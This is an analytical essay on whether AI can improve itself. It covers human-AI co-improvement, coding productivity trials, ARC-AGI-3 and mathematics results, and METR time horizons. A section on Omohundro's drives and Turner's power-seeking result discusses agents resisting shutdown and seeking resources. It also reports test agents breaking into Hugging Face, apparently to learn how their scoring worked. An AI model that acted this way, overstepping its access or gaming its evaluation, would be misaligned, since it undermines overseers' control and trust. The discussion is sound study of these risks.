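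This argument challenges the third step, that a machine can work on better AI, mainly if the machine is supposed to work alone. It is weaker against a loop that includes people. If a company's staff, chips and models together improve AI ever faster, the effects on everyone else are much the same, whatever counts as the "self" being improved. The human parts of the loop limit its speed only if they are slow and AI cannot take them over.

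Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers the worry that AI research lacks clear signals of progress. He argues that it has plenty of measures that software can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements found on one measure also tend to carry over to other tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most current language models, to translate text, and it also worked for images.

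Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game, and in obtaining the data to train on it. Patel agrees that data matter a lot. In a study he helped to fund, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, and he sees no reason why AI could not do that work. It is less clear from his examples whether AI can also choose the measures, since people chose all of them. If an agent picked a worthwhile research question, noticed when its own measure had stopped tracking real progress and replaced it with a better one, that would largely answer Salvaggio.

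## The view that people and machines will improve together

Some researchers think the best general problem solver will combine human and machine intelligence, at least for a long time. People and AI would then keep improving together, instead of AI taking over the work.

### Licklider's symbiosis

This idea is older than Good's paper. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped for a partnership as close as the one between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, in which the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food. People would set the goals, propose hypotheses and judge the results. Computers would do the routine work, such as turning a hypothesis into a model and testing it against data. Licklider contrasted this with systems that engineers had tried to automate completely, where people did only the jobs that had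 proved too hard for the machine.

His evidence came from tracking his own work in 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and calculating. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise the same way. He spent hours converting the figures and a few seconds learning what he wanted to know. If a computer had done that 85% instantly, he would have finished in less than a sixth of the time.

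Licklider acknowledged that notes on one person, himself, were weak evidence for a general figure. But he also noticed that he had often chosen problems based on how much clerical work they would take. A computer could therefore change which problems people attempt, as well as how fast they solve them.

### Engelbart's bootstrapping

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) proposed a research programme to make people better at solving complex problems. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their tools, language and methods. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) gave the example of a typewriter that can copy passages from earlier drafts. At first it only saves typing. But then writers can write down their thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, which lets them handle more complicated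 arguments and invent new ways of working.

Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. It is fairly easy to tell whether they have improved, because a program either works or it doesn't. More importantly, the researchers would be writing programs themselves, so any tool that helped programmers would also help the researchers develop the next one.

Engelbart suggested that four to six people work on getting better at the programming their own research required. They might write a program that searches other programs and answers questions about them, use it to find faults in their next tool, and use that tool to build another. He preferred quick, rough tools to carefully engineered ones, because the group could start using them sooner. If there was no obvious gain after a year or so, the group should adopt more scientific methods. Later, one team would keep improving the researchers'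 own tools while another turned the results into products for everyone else.

Engelbart called this bootstrapping. Decades later, in his talk *Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ and Aerospace Industry* (1999), he described it as a way to "improve the way we improve". The Doug Engelbart Institute's *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* applies it to any organisation. For a mousetrap company, making mousetraps is the A activity. Introducing a better production process is a B activity, because it improves A. Finding better ways to choose and test such processes is a C activity, because it improves B. A gain in C can make every later round of improvement faster, including improvements to C itself.

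Engelbart described recursive self-improvement with people in every round three years before Good described a version without them. He thought the research could "probably spiral upwards indefinitely", but like Good he did not show that the gains would continue. Better tools would speed up only the programming. The group would need better methods and training to decide faster what to build and how to use it, and Engelbart counted these as parts of the system.

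### Co-improvement

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two AI researchers at Meta, propose a version of this view for today's AI in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They argue that developers should build AI that is good at doing research with people, instead of trying to remove people from it as soon as possible. Developers would write tests of how well a model collaborates at each stage of research, from choosing a problem to analysing what went wrong, and then train models to do better on those tests, as they have already done for coding. The AI would also help the human researchers understand more and work better, so both would improve.

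Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to be faster than autonomous self-improvement, because AI cannot yet do all the research and because people and AI are good at different things. They note that past breakthroughs took human researchers much effort and many dead ends, and often needed new data and new methods together, as with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and AlexNet, a model that learned from it. Help with any part of such a search would speed it up. They also think co-improvement is safer, since people could steer the work in every round.

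Weston and Foerster's paper argues for a position and has no experiment that compares the two approaches. The argument that collaboration is faster also gets weaker as AI improves, and they expect AI to surpass people on all measures in the long run. Training AI to collaborate might even bring that forward, because a model that can suggest a good experiment to a human colleague can also suggest it to another copy of itself.

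They accept that successful co-improvement would end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself, but they want people to remain necessary to scientific, economic and other decisions. By that stage, people would probably be necessary because society had decided to keep them involved, rather than because the research could not continue without them. Co-improvement could then still be defended as safer, but no longer as faster.

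### Societies of people and agents

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, Science, 2026) rejects the idea of a single machine that improves itself until it is far beyond everyone else. It argues that intelligence has always grown through new forms of social organisation. Primate intelligence rose with the size of social groups, language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without knowing what the accounts did for the economy.

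Like Chollet, Evans and colleagues place much of human intelligence outside the individual brain, but they go further and expect the next step to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, in groups that keep changing. One person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could also make copies of itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. Evans and colleagues want researchers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A court, for example, works because the roles of judge and jury are well defined, whoever fills them.

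Their most direct evidence is an earlier study in which Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B work through hard problems by simulating a debate between different perspectives. They strengthened this conversational style experimentally and report that it helps cause the models' higher accuracy. Developers had not trained for this kind of debate, and it increased by itself when training rewarded only correct answers.

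This is good evidence that a variety of perspectives helps with reasoning, but weak evidence that people have to supply it. If one model can simulate a useful debate, a society of agents might need no human members. The automated workforce that Chan and colleagues describe would be such a society, made up of millions of automated researchers and perhaps no humans. Evans and colleagues state that humans will remain in the loop, but their history of intelligence does not show that this will happen.

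They also use "intelligence explosion" unusually, to mean the appearance of a new social unit of thinking. So when they write that the explosion "is already here", they aren't saying that years of AI progress now take months. A society of agents could also produce that kind of speed-up, so their argument is mostly about what form an explosion would take.

### Trials of programmers with AI

Programming has turned out to be one of the easiest fields in which to test human-machine combinations, as Engelbart expected. Researchers usually try to measure uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI than without it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three experiments in which companies gave a random subset of their developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, those using the assistant completed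 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and less experienced developers gained more.

A trial in early 2025 had the opposite result. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one (METR, 2026). Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, the developers thought they had been 20% faster. The trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up, but it is much too old to show the effect of current agents.

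In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. METR does not trust these figures because some developers found AI so useful that they avoided working without it. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work that way, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

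Suppose AI makes no difference to half of a developer's tasks and cuts the time for the other half by 90%. If the developer withholds the second half from the trial, it will find no speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers also now worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models do speed developers up materially, but the trial cannot show by how much.

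Data from ordinary work avoid some of these problems, but without random assignment it is harder to tell what AI caused. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that gave them unlimited use of AI tools. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output within a year. The measure was pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues can check before they become part of the product. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2.

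He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues in the same months. They could link an increase of about 1.5 times to a developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so AI could have caused all of it or none. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The effect of starting to use AI was 44% in newer codebases and 12% in old ones, where it could have been chance. That might help explain METR's early result, because its developers worked on mature projects.

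### Does human review become the bottleneck?

More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. With all the tools combined, including agents that work on their own, developers saved 180% more sets of changes but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more versions of their software. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not.

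Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the human work between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple case where the two count equally, finished output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where C is the amount of code and H is the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises finished output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

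Some of the drop could be due to developers putting more changes into each release. The study also leaves out software that companies use only internally, which includes most of the code for AI research. Still, the study is fairly strong evidence that figures for code overstate the gain in finished software.

Review came under pressure at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. The company coped mainly by relying less on people. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

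So human review limits the pace only while an organisation requires it. Developers at the company did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But that measure does not capture undiscovered faults or code that will be hard to maintain.

Human review has also become less common in some open-source work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI close without an explicit review, perhaps because many are for easy tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that showed signs of it. The gap disappeared when contributors were weighted more equally, so it probably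 comes from a minority who submit many pull requests. The review rate for "fleet operators" fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

### A lasting combination or a stage on the way?

Licklider thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, but that until then people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together, in what he called symbiosis. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military importance on their own until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

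AI has since begun to do some of the work he reserved for people. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. An automated system has also come up with research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. But people still add something, since OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

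The evidence for a human bottleneck is also a reason to doubt that the combination of people and machines is stable. If more code adds almost nothing until people catch up, a company gains most by automating what people still do. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises firms to look for where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there. Companies that follow this advice will keep shifting work from people to AI, as the company with the doubling target did when it automated review. The shift would stop if some part of research remained too hard for AI, or if laws or customers required a person to make certain decisions.

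Some forecasters use the term Superhuman AI Researcher for the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Even then, a mixed team might do better than either. People would stop speeding up research only when they had nothing useful to add to an AI team, or when waiting for them slowed the team more than their ideas helped. They could still oversee the work, but Chan and colleagues warn that people who are less involved in the research may lose the expertise they need to notice and fix problems.

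## Whether skill on known problems carries over to new ones

People still contribute to an AI research team partly by handling problems that nobody prepared the AI for. If AI can handle such problems too, then a machine can solve problems of arbitrary kinds, which is the first step of the argument. One mathematical theorem seems to rule out such a machine.

### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorem for search. They proved that search methods that never look in the same place twice all do equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

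Take three boxes, A, B and C, each of which either holds a coin or is empty. There are eight possible arrangements. One solver opens the boxes in alphabetical order. Another opens A first, then C if A is empty, and B last. Over the eight arrangements, each solver finds a coin on the first try in four, on the second in two and on the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no coin. No rule can do better, because finding A empty gives no information about B or C.

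Suppose that C always holds a coin when A is empty. Six arrangements remain, and the second solver never needs more than two tries, while the alphabetical one sometimes needs three. If C were instead always empty when A is empty, the second solver would do worse than the alphabetical one. The second solver therefore has an advantage only when its assumption about the boxes is true.

The theorem therefore rules out a solver that beats all others on every possible problem. But almost all of those problems have almost no structure. Fewer than one in a thousand long strings of zeros and ones have a description more than ten digits shorter than the string. Most problems people care about do have structure. For example, neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and the laws of physics are the same today as yesterday. That is why Aaronson could call the theorem trivial when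 Chollet used it against the idea of general intelligence. Chollet is still right on the smaller point that every solver assumes some kind of structure and is general only over problems that have it.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence in 2007 that builds in such an assumption, namely that simple worlds matter more than complicated ones. Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

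Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, with rewards that add up to at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
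- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. An agent scores well if it earns rewards in many environments, especially simple ones. Generality is then a matter of degree, which fits the weaker reading of "arbitrary" that people defend.

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far. It gives shorter programs more weight and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

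No computer can run AIXI. To find the shortest program that fits the observations, it would have to try all the shorter ones, and some of those never stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. Hutter also designed a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and gives each a time limit, but the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit, reaching about 10^30 at 100 bits. AIXI is useful as a definition of the ideal, but it doesn't show how close a real system is to that ideal.

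### Chollet's alternative

Legg and Hutter count only the rewards, however much preparation they took. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that this sort of measure confuses intelligence with skill. If two people play a card game equally well, one after five hands and the other after 5,000, they have the same skill, but the first learned far more efficiently. Chollet defined intelligence as this efficiency. A system is more intelligent if it needs less built-in knowledge and less experience to become good at a given range of tasks, and it gets more credit for tasks unlike those it has met before.

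Developers can make an AI system skilled at a task by training it on enough data, but that skill may not carry over to new tasks. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself may beat every human and still be unable to learn draughts. Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that a correct answer does not reveal the method behind it, so a system might pass a test by using either a general skill or a trick that works only on that test. A test of generality therefore has to make such tricks hard to prepare.

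### What an ARC-AGI-3 game asks of a player

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has built a series of tests based on his definition. The newest, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win.

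A player has to try things out, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan a way to reach it. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and they tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. They kept the games used for scoring private and made them different from the public examples.

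The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful human finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI system takes 20, the system gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. With 100 actions it would get 1%, though in practice the test stops a system at about five times the human number. Later levels count for more, so a system that matched people on the first of five levels in every game and then got stuck would score about 7%.

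The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level, so the figure doesn't mean that an average person solves all of them.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When the test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four models in the launch results, at 0.5%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1% and could not reliably finish even the easy first levels.

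Scores then rose very quickly, but they depend heavily on the software around the model. A game takes many separate requests to the model, usually one for each move. In the standard setup, only the notes the model writes carry over from one request to the next. An adapted setup uses the memory functions that a developer provides for its own models, which return the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condense the record when it gets long. The later figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

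| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

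The standard setup is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the adapted setup is a better guide to what a company's own agents can do, since a company is unlikely to switch off its agents' memory. ARC Prize says the adapter only manages memory and gives no hints about the games. The 37-point gap for GPT-6 Astra therefore suggests that it failed mostly because it lost track of what it had worked out, and much less often because it could not work out the rules. OpenAI had argued in July that this was happening to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model solved all six levels of a game once it could keep its reasoning between moves. Until then, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past that game's first level.

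With a setup that people had written for particular games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on a different game. The strategy came from the people who wrote the setup, and it did not carry over. The foundation therefore keeps results from such setups off its official leaderboard.

Some systems learn new games only partly on their own. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56% on a public competition leaderboard with an open model, a single graphics card and no internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions and write confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs to files. They learned each game as they played it, since nobody trained the model on the test games. But Frieder designed their method of investigation, and devising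 such a method is part of what the test is supposed to measure.

### How much the games prove

These results are strong evidence that the best models can now learn unfamiliar rules from a few actions. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of each game by turning the game into a compact set of logical rules, written in a shorthand it invented as it played.

By Chollet's standard, though, actions are only one of the resources that matter. The nearly perfect run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while people finish most of the games in a few minutes. The score also does not account for how much the model reasons between moves or how much experience it got in training. Outsiders don't know how many similar games OpenAI's models had practised on. The foundation believes that developers' training data covered its two earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. For example, Google's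 Gemini 3's reasoning used the correct code numbers for the tests' colours, although the prompt did not mention the colour code.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but not proof of artificial general intelligence. He thinks the main unknown is how robust the ability is, and he expects models to do best where a computer can check the answer. Even if practice explains part of the score, the models had to discover the rules of the private games, so memorising solutions would not have been enough.

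### Problems nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid the worry about leaked answers, because a model cannot have seen a solution in its training text if none is known. Ordinary mathematics tests no longer separate the best models very well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with known answers.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that any network in which no single link holds two parts together has a collection of loops that uses every link exactly twice. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

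In 2025 Roitblat argued that AI models would not be able to solve "insight" problems unless someone had already published the answer. His example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. Trying out arrangements takes extremely long, but the answer must be no, because each domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners are the same colour. Roitblat thought that models could report such an insight but not find a new one. The proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that view, since generations of mathematicians had tried the obvious approaches to these problems.

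He argues more convincingly that people do much of the work before the machine starts. He distinguishes well-structured problems, which have a definite goal, a known set of moves and a test for success, from ill-structured ones such as what to do about climate change. Mathematicians had already stated both conjectures precisely, and others can check a proof line by line. The training text also contains an enormous amount of mathematics.

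*ARC-AGI-3* is some help here because its games need hardly any knowledge and the player has to discover the goal. Each game still has a definite winning condition, though, and the screen shows when the player has met it.

Success in one of these areas did not guarantee success in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, but it scored so low on the games in their standard setup that OpenAI was "puzzled". The weaker memory in that setup explained part of the low score, but a person who could prove the conjecture would probably not need a special setup to complete a puzzle game.

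### Mistakes on easy questions

Models that can help to prove famous theorems still get some very easy questions wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often. Their test has 544 questions, made up of 136 originals and three close variants of each, for instance with other names or a different layout. One question shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

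Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier panel got it wrong, so the test exaggerates how often models fail in everyday use. They also required that at least three of four people could solve the original question in each group. Each of the 18 models they tested answered every question six times, without tools.

On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get every answer right in a group of four versions, with four tries at each. The five models averaged 86%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some drop is unavoidable when all 16 answers have to be correct, since even a model that made independent mistakes 1% of the time would fail about 15% of the groups.

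Individual human testers, working without tools, got 91% of the final original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody measured how consistent people would be over 16 answers. People and models differed more in the types of mistake they made than in their total scores. In the wider pool of candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones and worst on mathematics and procedures, and the models did the reverse.

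Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. More reasoning does little to prevent these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its consistent accuracy fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and procedural questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual questions.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap on 17 visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the problems, and three people averaged 96.1%. Developers have since replaced that model, so the gap today could be a lot smaller.

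Most of the failures in *Humanity's First Exam* look like occasional lapses rather than missing abilities. When one of the better models failed on a group of four versions of a question, it usually answered three of them correctly on every try, so the skill generally did carry over to a slightly different question. In about 8% of wrong answers, however, the model answered a familiar version of the question and ignored what had changed. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after someone had altered the crucial condition. These are real failures to carry skill over, and they are easy to miss because the answers sound right.

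### What "arbitrary problems" can reasonably mean

The evidence supports a fairly broad version of the first step. The best models can solve many unfamiliar problems if the problems have structure to discover, the models can get the relevant information in a form they handle well, and there is some way to tell whether an attempt has worked. That is far more than the General Problem Solver could do, but it doesn't cover everything people deal with, including deciding what the problem is.

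Poor visual perception probably matters least for AI research, where most of the material is code, text and numbers. It matters more when an agent has to find resources by using unfamiliar websites or inspecting equipment.

Lapses matter more as tasks get longer. If every step of a plan has a 99% chance of success and no mistake can be undone, a plan of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the plan succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that writes code can often catch its mistakes by running a test, but an agent that has misread a changed condition may keep working competently towards the wrong goal.

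The lack of checkable answers is the most serious gap for self-improvement, because it makes research taste hard to train. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize Foundation plans to release a fourth test in early 2027 that requires new ideas. The foundation calls what is missing the "invention gap". The mathematical results suggest this gap is already smaller than many sceptics thought, at least when someone else chooses the question.

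## Whether AI can plan long tasks and find the resources they need

The second step of the argument is that a general problem solver could make its own plans and find whatever it lacks. Long projects usually require this because, unlike an *ARC-AGI-3* game or a mathematical conjecture, they don't come with a goal and nearly everything a solver needs to reach it.

### The parts of a plan

Suppose a museum asks an agent to turn 50,000 old letters into a searchable online archive for $3,000. The agent first has to set subgoals, such as scanning, transcribing and indexing the letters. It also has to estimate costs. If transcription software costs five cents a letter, transcribing them all takes $2,500 and leaves $500 for the rest. Then the agent has to notice what it still needs, perhaps permission from the copyright holders, and get other people to provide it.

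Finally, the agent has to revise the plan when something fails. If the software cannot read a tenth of the letters, and transcribing those by hand costs a dollar a letter, the project is at least $4,500 short. The agent now needs volunteers, more money or a smaller archive. A good planner would have tried 200 letters first, for $10, and discovered the problem before spending the rest of the money.

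Today's agents learn in training much of what a programmer had to list for the General Problem Solver. They still have to get every part of a task right. For example, a perfect set of transcriptions is of little use if the museum that wants to publish them doesn't have permission.

### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable planner reason to acquire resources and improve itself. One of his examples is a robot built only to play chess. Even though nobody told it to, the robot has reason to seek computing power to look further ahead, and money to buy that power. It also has reason to improve its program so that it wins more games, and to avoid being switched off, because then it couldn't win any. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless something explicitly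 counteracts them.

The argument has four premises: the system chooses actions by predicting how they will affect its goal; it understands the world and itself well enough to see that resources and improvements would help; their benefit outweighs what it gives up to get them; and nothing in its goal or design rules them out. All four could be true of a robot that tries to win as many games as possible, forever. If the robot only has to win one game this afternoon, spending an hour earning money for new computer chips is probably a waste of time.

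In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most goals is to keep more options open. For example, suppose an agent can turn left, which leads to one outcome, or right, which lets it choose among three others. If its favourite is equally likely to be any of the four, turning right is best three times out of four. Money and computing power also give an agent more outcomes to choose from.

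The main objection is that this argument describes ideal agents, and trained models may not share their tendencies. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, so it may produce a collection of habits rather than a single goal that the model pursues by every available means. A model trained on thousands of programming tasks might learn to stop when the tests pass, even if more computing power would let it check its work further.

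I think the objection is right that the drives don't follow from having a goal. But training could still produce similar behaviour. Agents that look for a missing file or tool finish more long tasks, so reinforcement learning will tend to strengthen the habit. Whether they also respect limits on where they may look depends on the training, and people have to observe them to find out.

In one worrying case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. This is good evidence that trained agents sometimes seek resources nobody has given them, in this case information, but it doesn't show that almost any goal would lead them to do so.

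### How METR measures time horizons

A planner may look for resources and still lack the skill to finish a project. The best-known measure of that skill is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It doesn't test the parts of planning separately, but a long task usually requires several of them.

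METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times tasks and tests AI agents on them. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs four hours and another nine, the task counts as six hours long (√(4 × 9) = 6). An agent then attempts each task six times. Software checks the results, and people review attempts that look like cheating.

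METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. On this scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty. The curve can be written as

odds of success = (h/t)^k

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an agent with h = 8 hours and k = 1. On eight-hour tasks its odds are 1 to 1, a success rate of 50%. On two-hour tasks the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, and on 32-hour tasks they are 1 to 4, or 20%. METR would report a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two.

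An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts only tasks that people cannot easily split into independent pieces, so an agent could not reach a 1,000-hour horizon by solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems. A typical long task is fixing a complicated program in which each repair reveals another fault. This makes the measure a fairly good test of whether an agent can revise a plan after failure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure in 2025, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

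### The November 2026 results

In METR's latest results, from November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

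The pace has probably increased. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) put it at 131 days, a little over four months, for the period since 2023. The estimates use different tasks and periods, so some of the change could come from the method.

METR's figures for the rate of growth are more trustworthy than its figures for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the models' time horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If the strongest people attempted the hardest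 tasks, that could distort the doubling time too, but the data to test this are not public.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth is less impressive than it looks on the usual chart. This matters less for recent models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes.

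### Why 80% horizons are much shorter

An agent that fails half the time is often useful if its user can check the result and try again. A comment on *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post about the trend, points out that reliability matters more when success is hard to verify or failure is expensive. The 80% horizon is a better guide for those jobs. It is shorter than the 50% horizon because agents succeed more often on shorter tasks.

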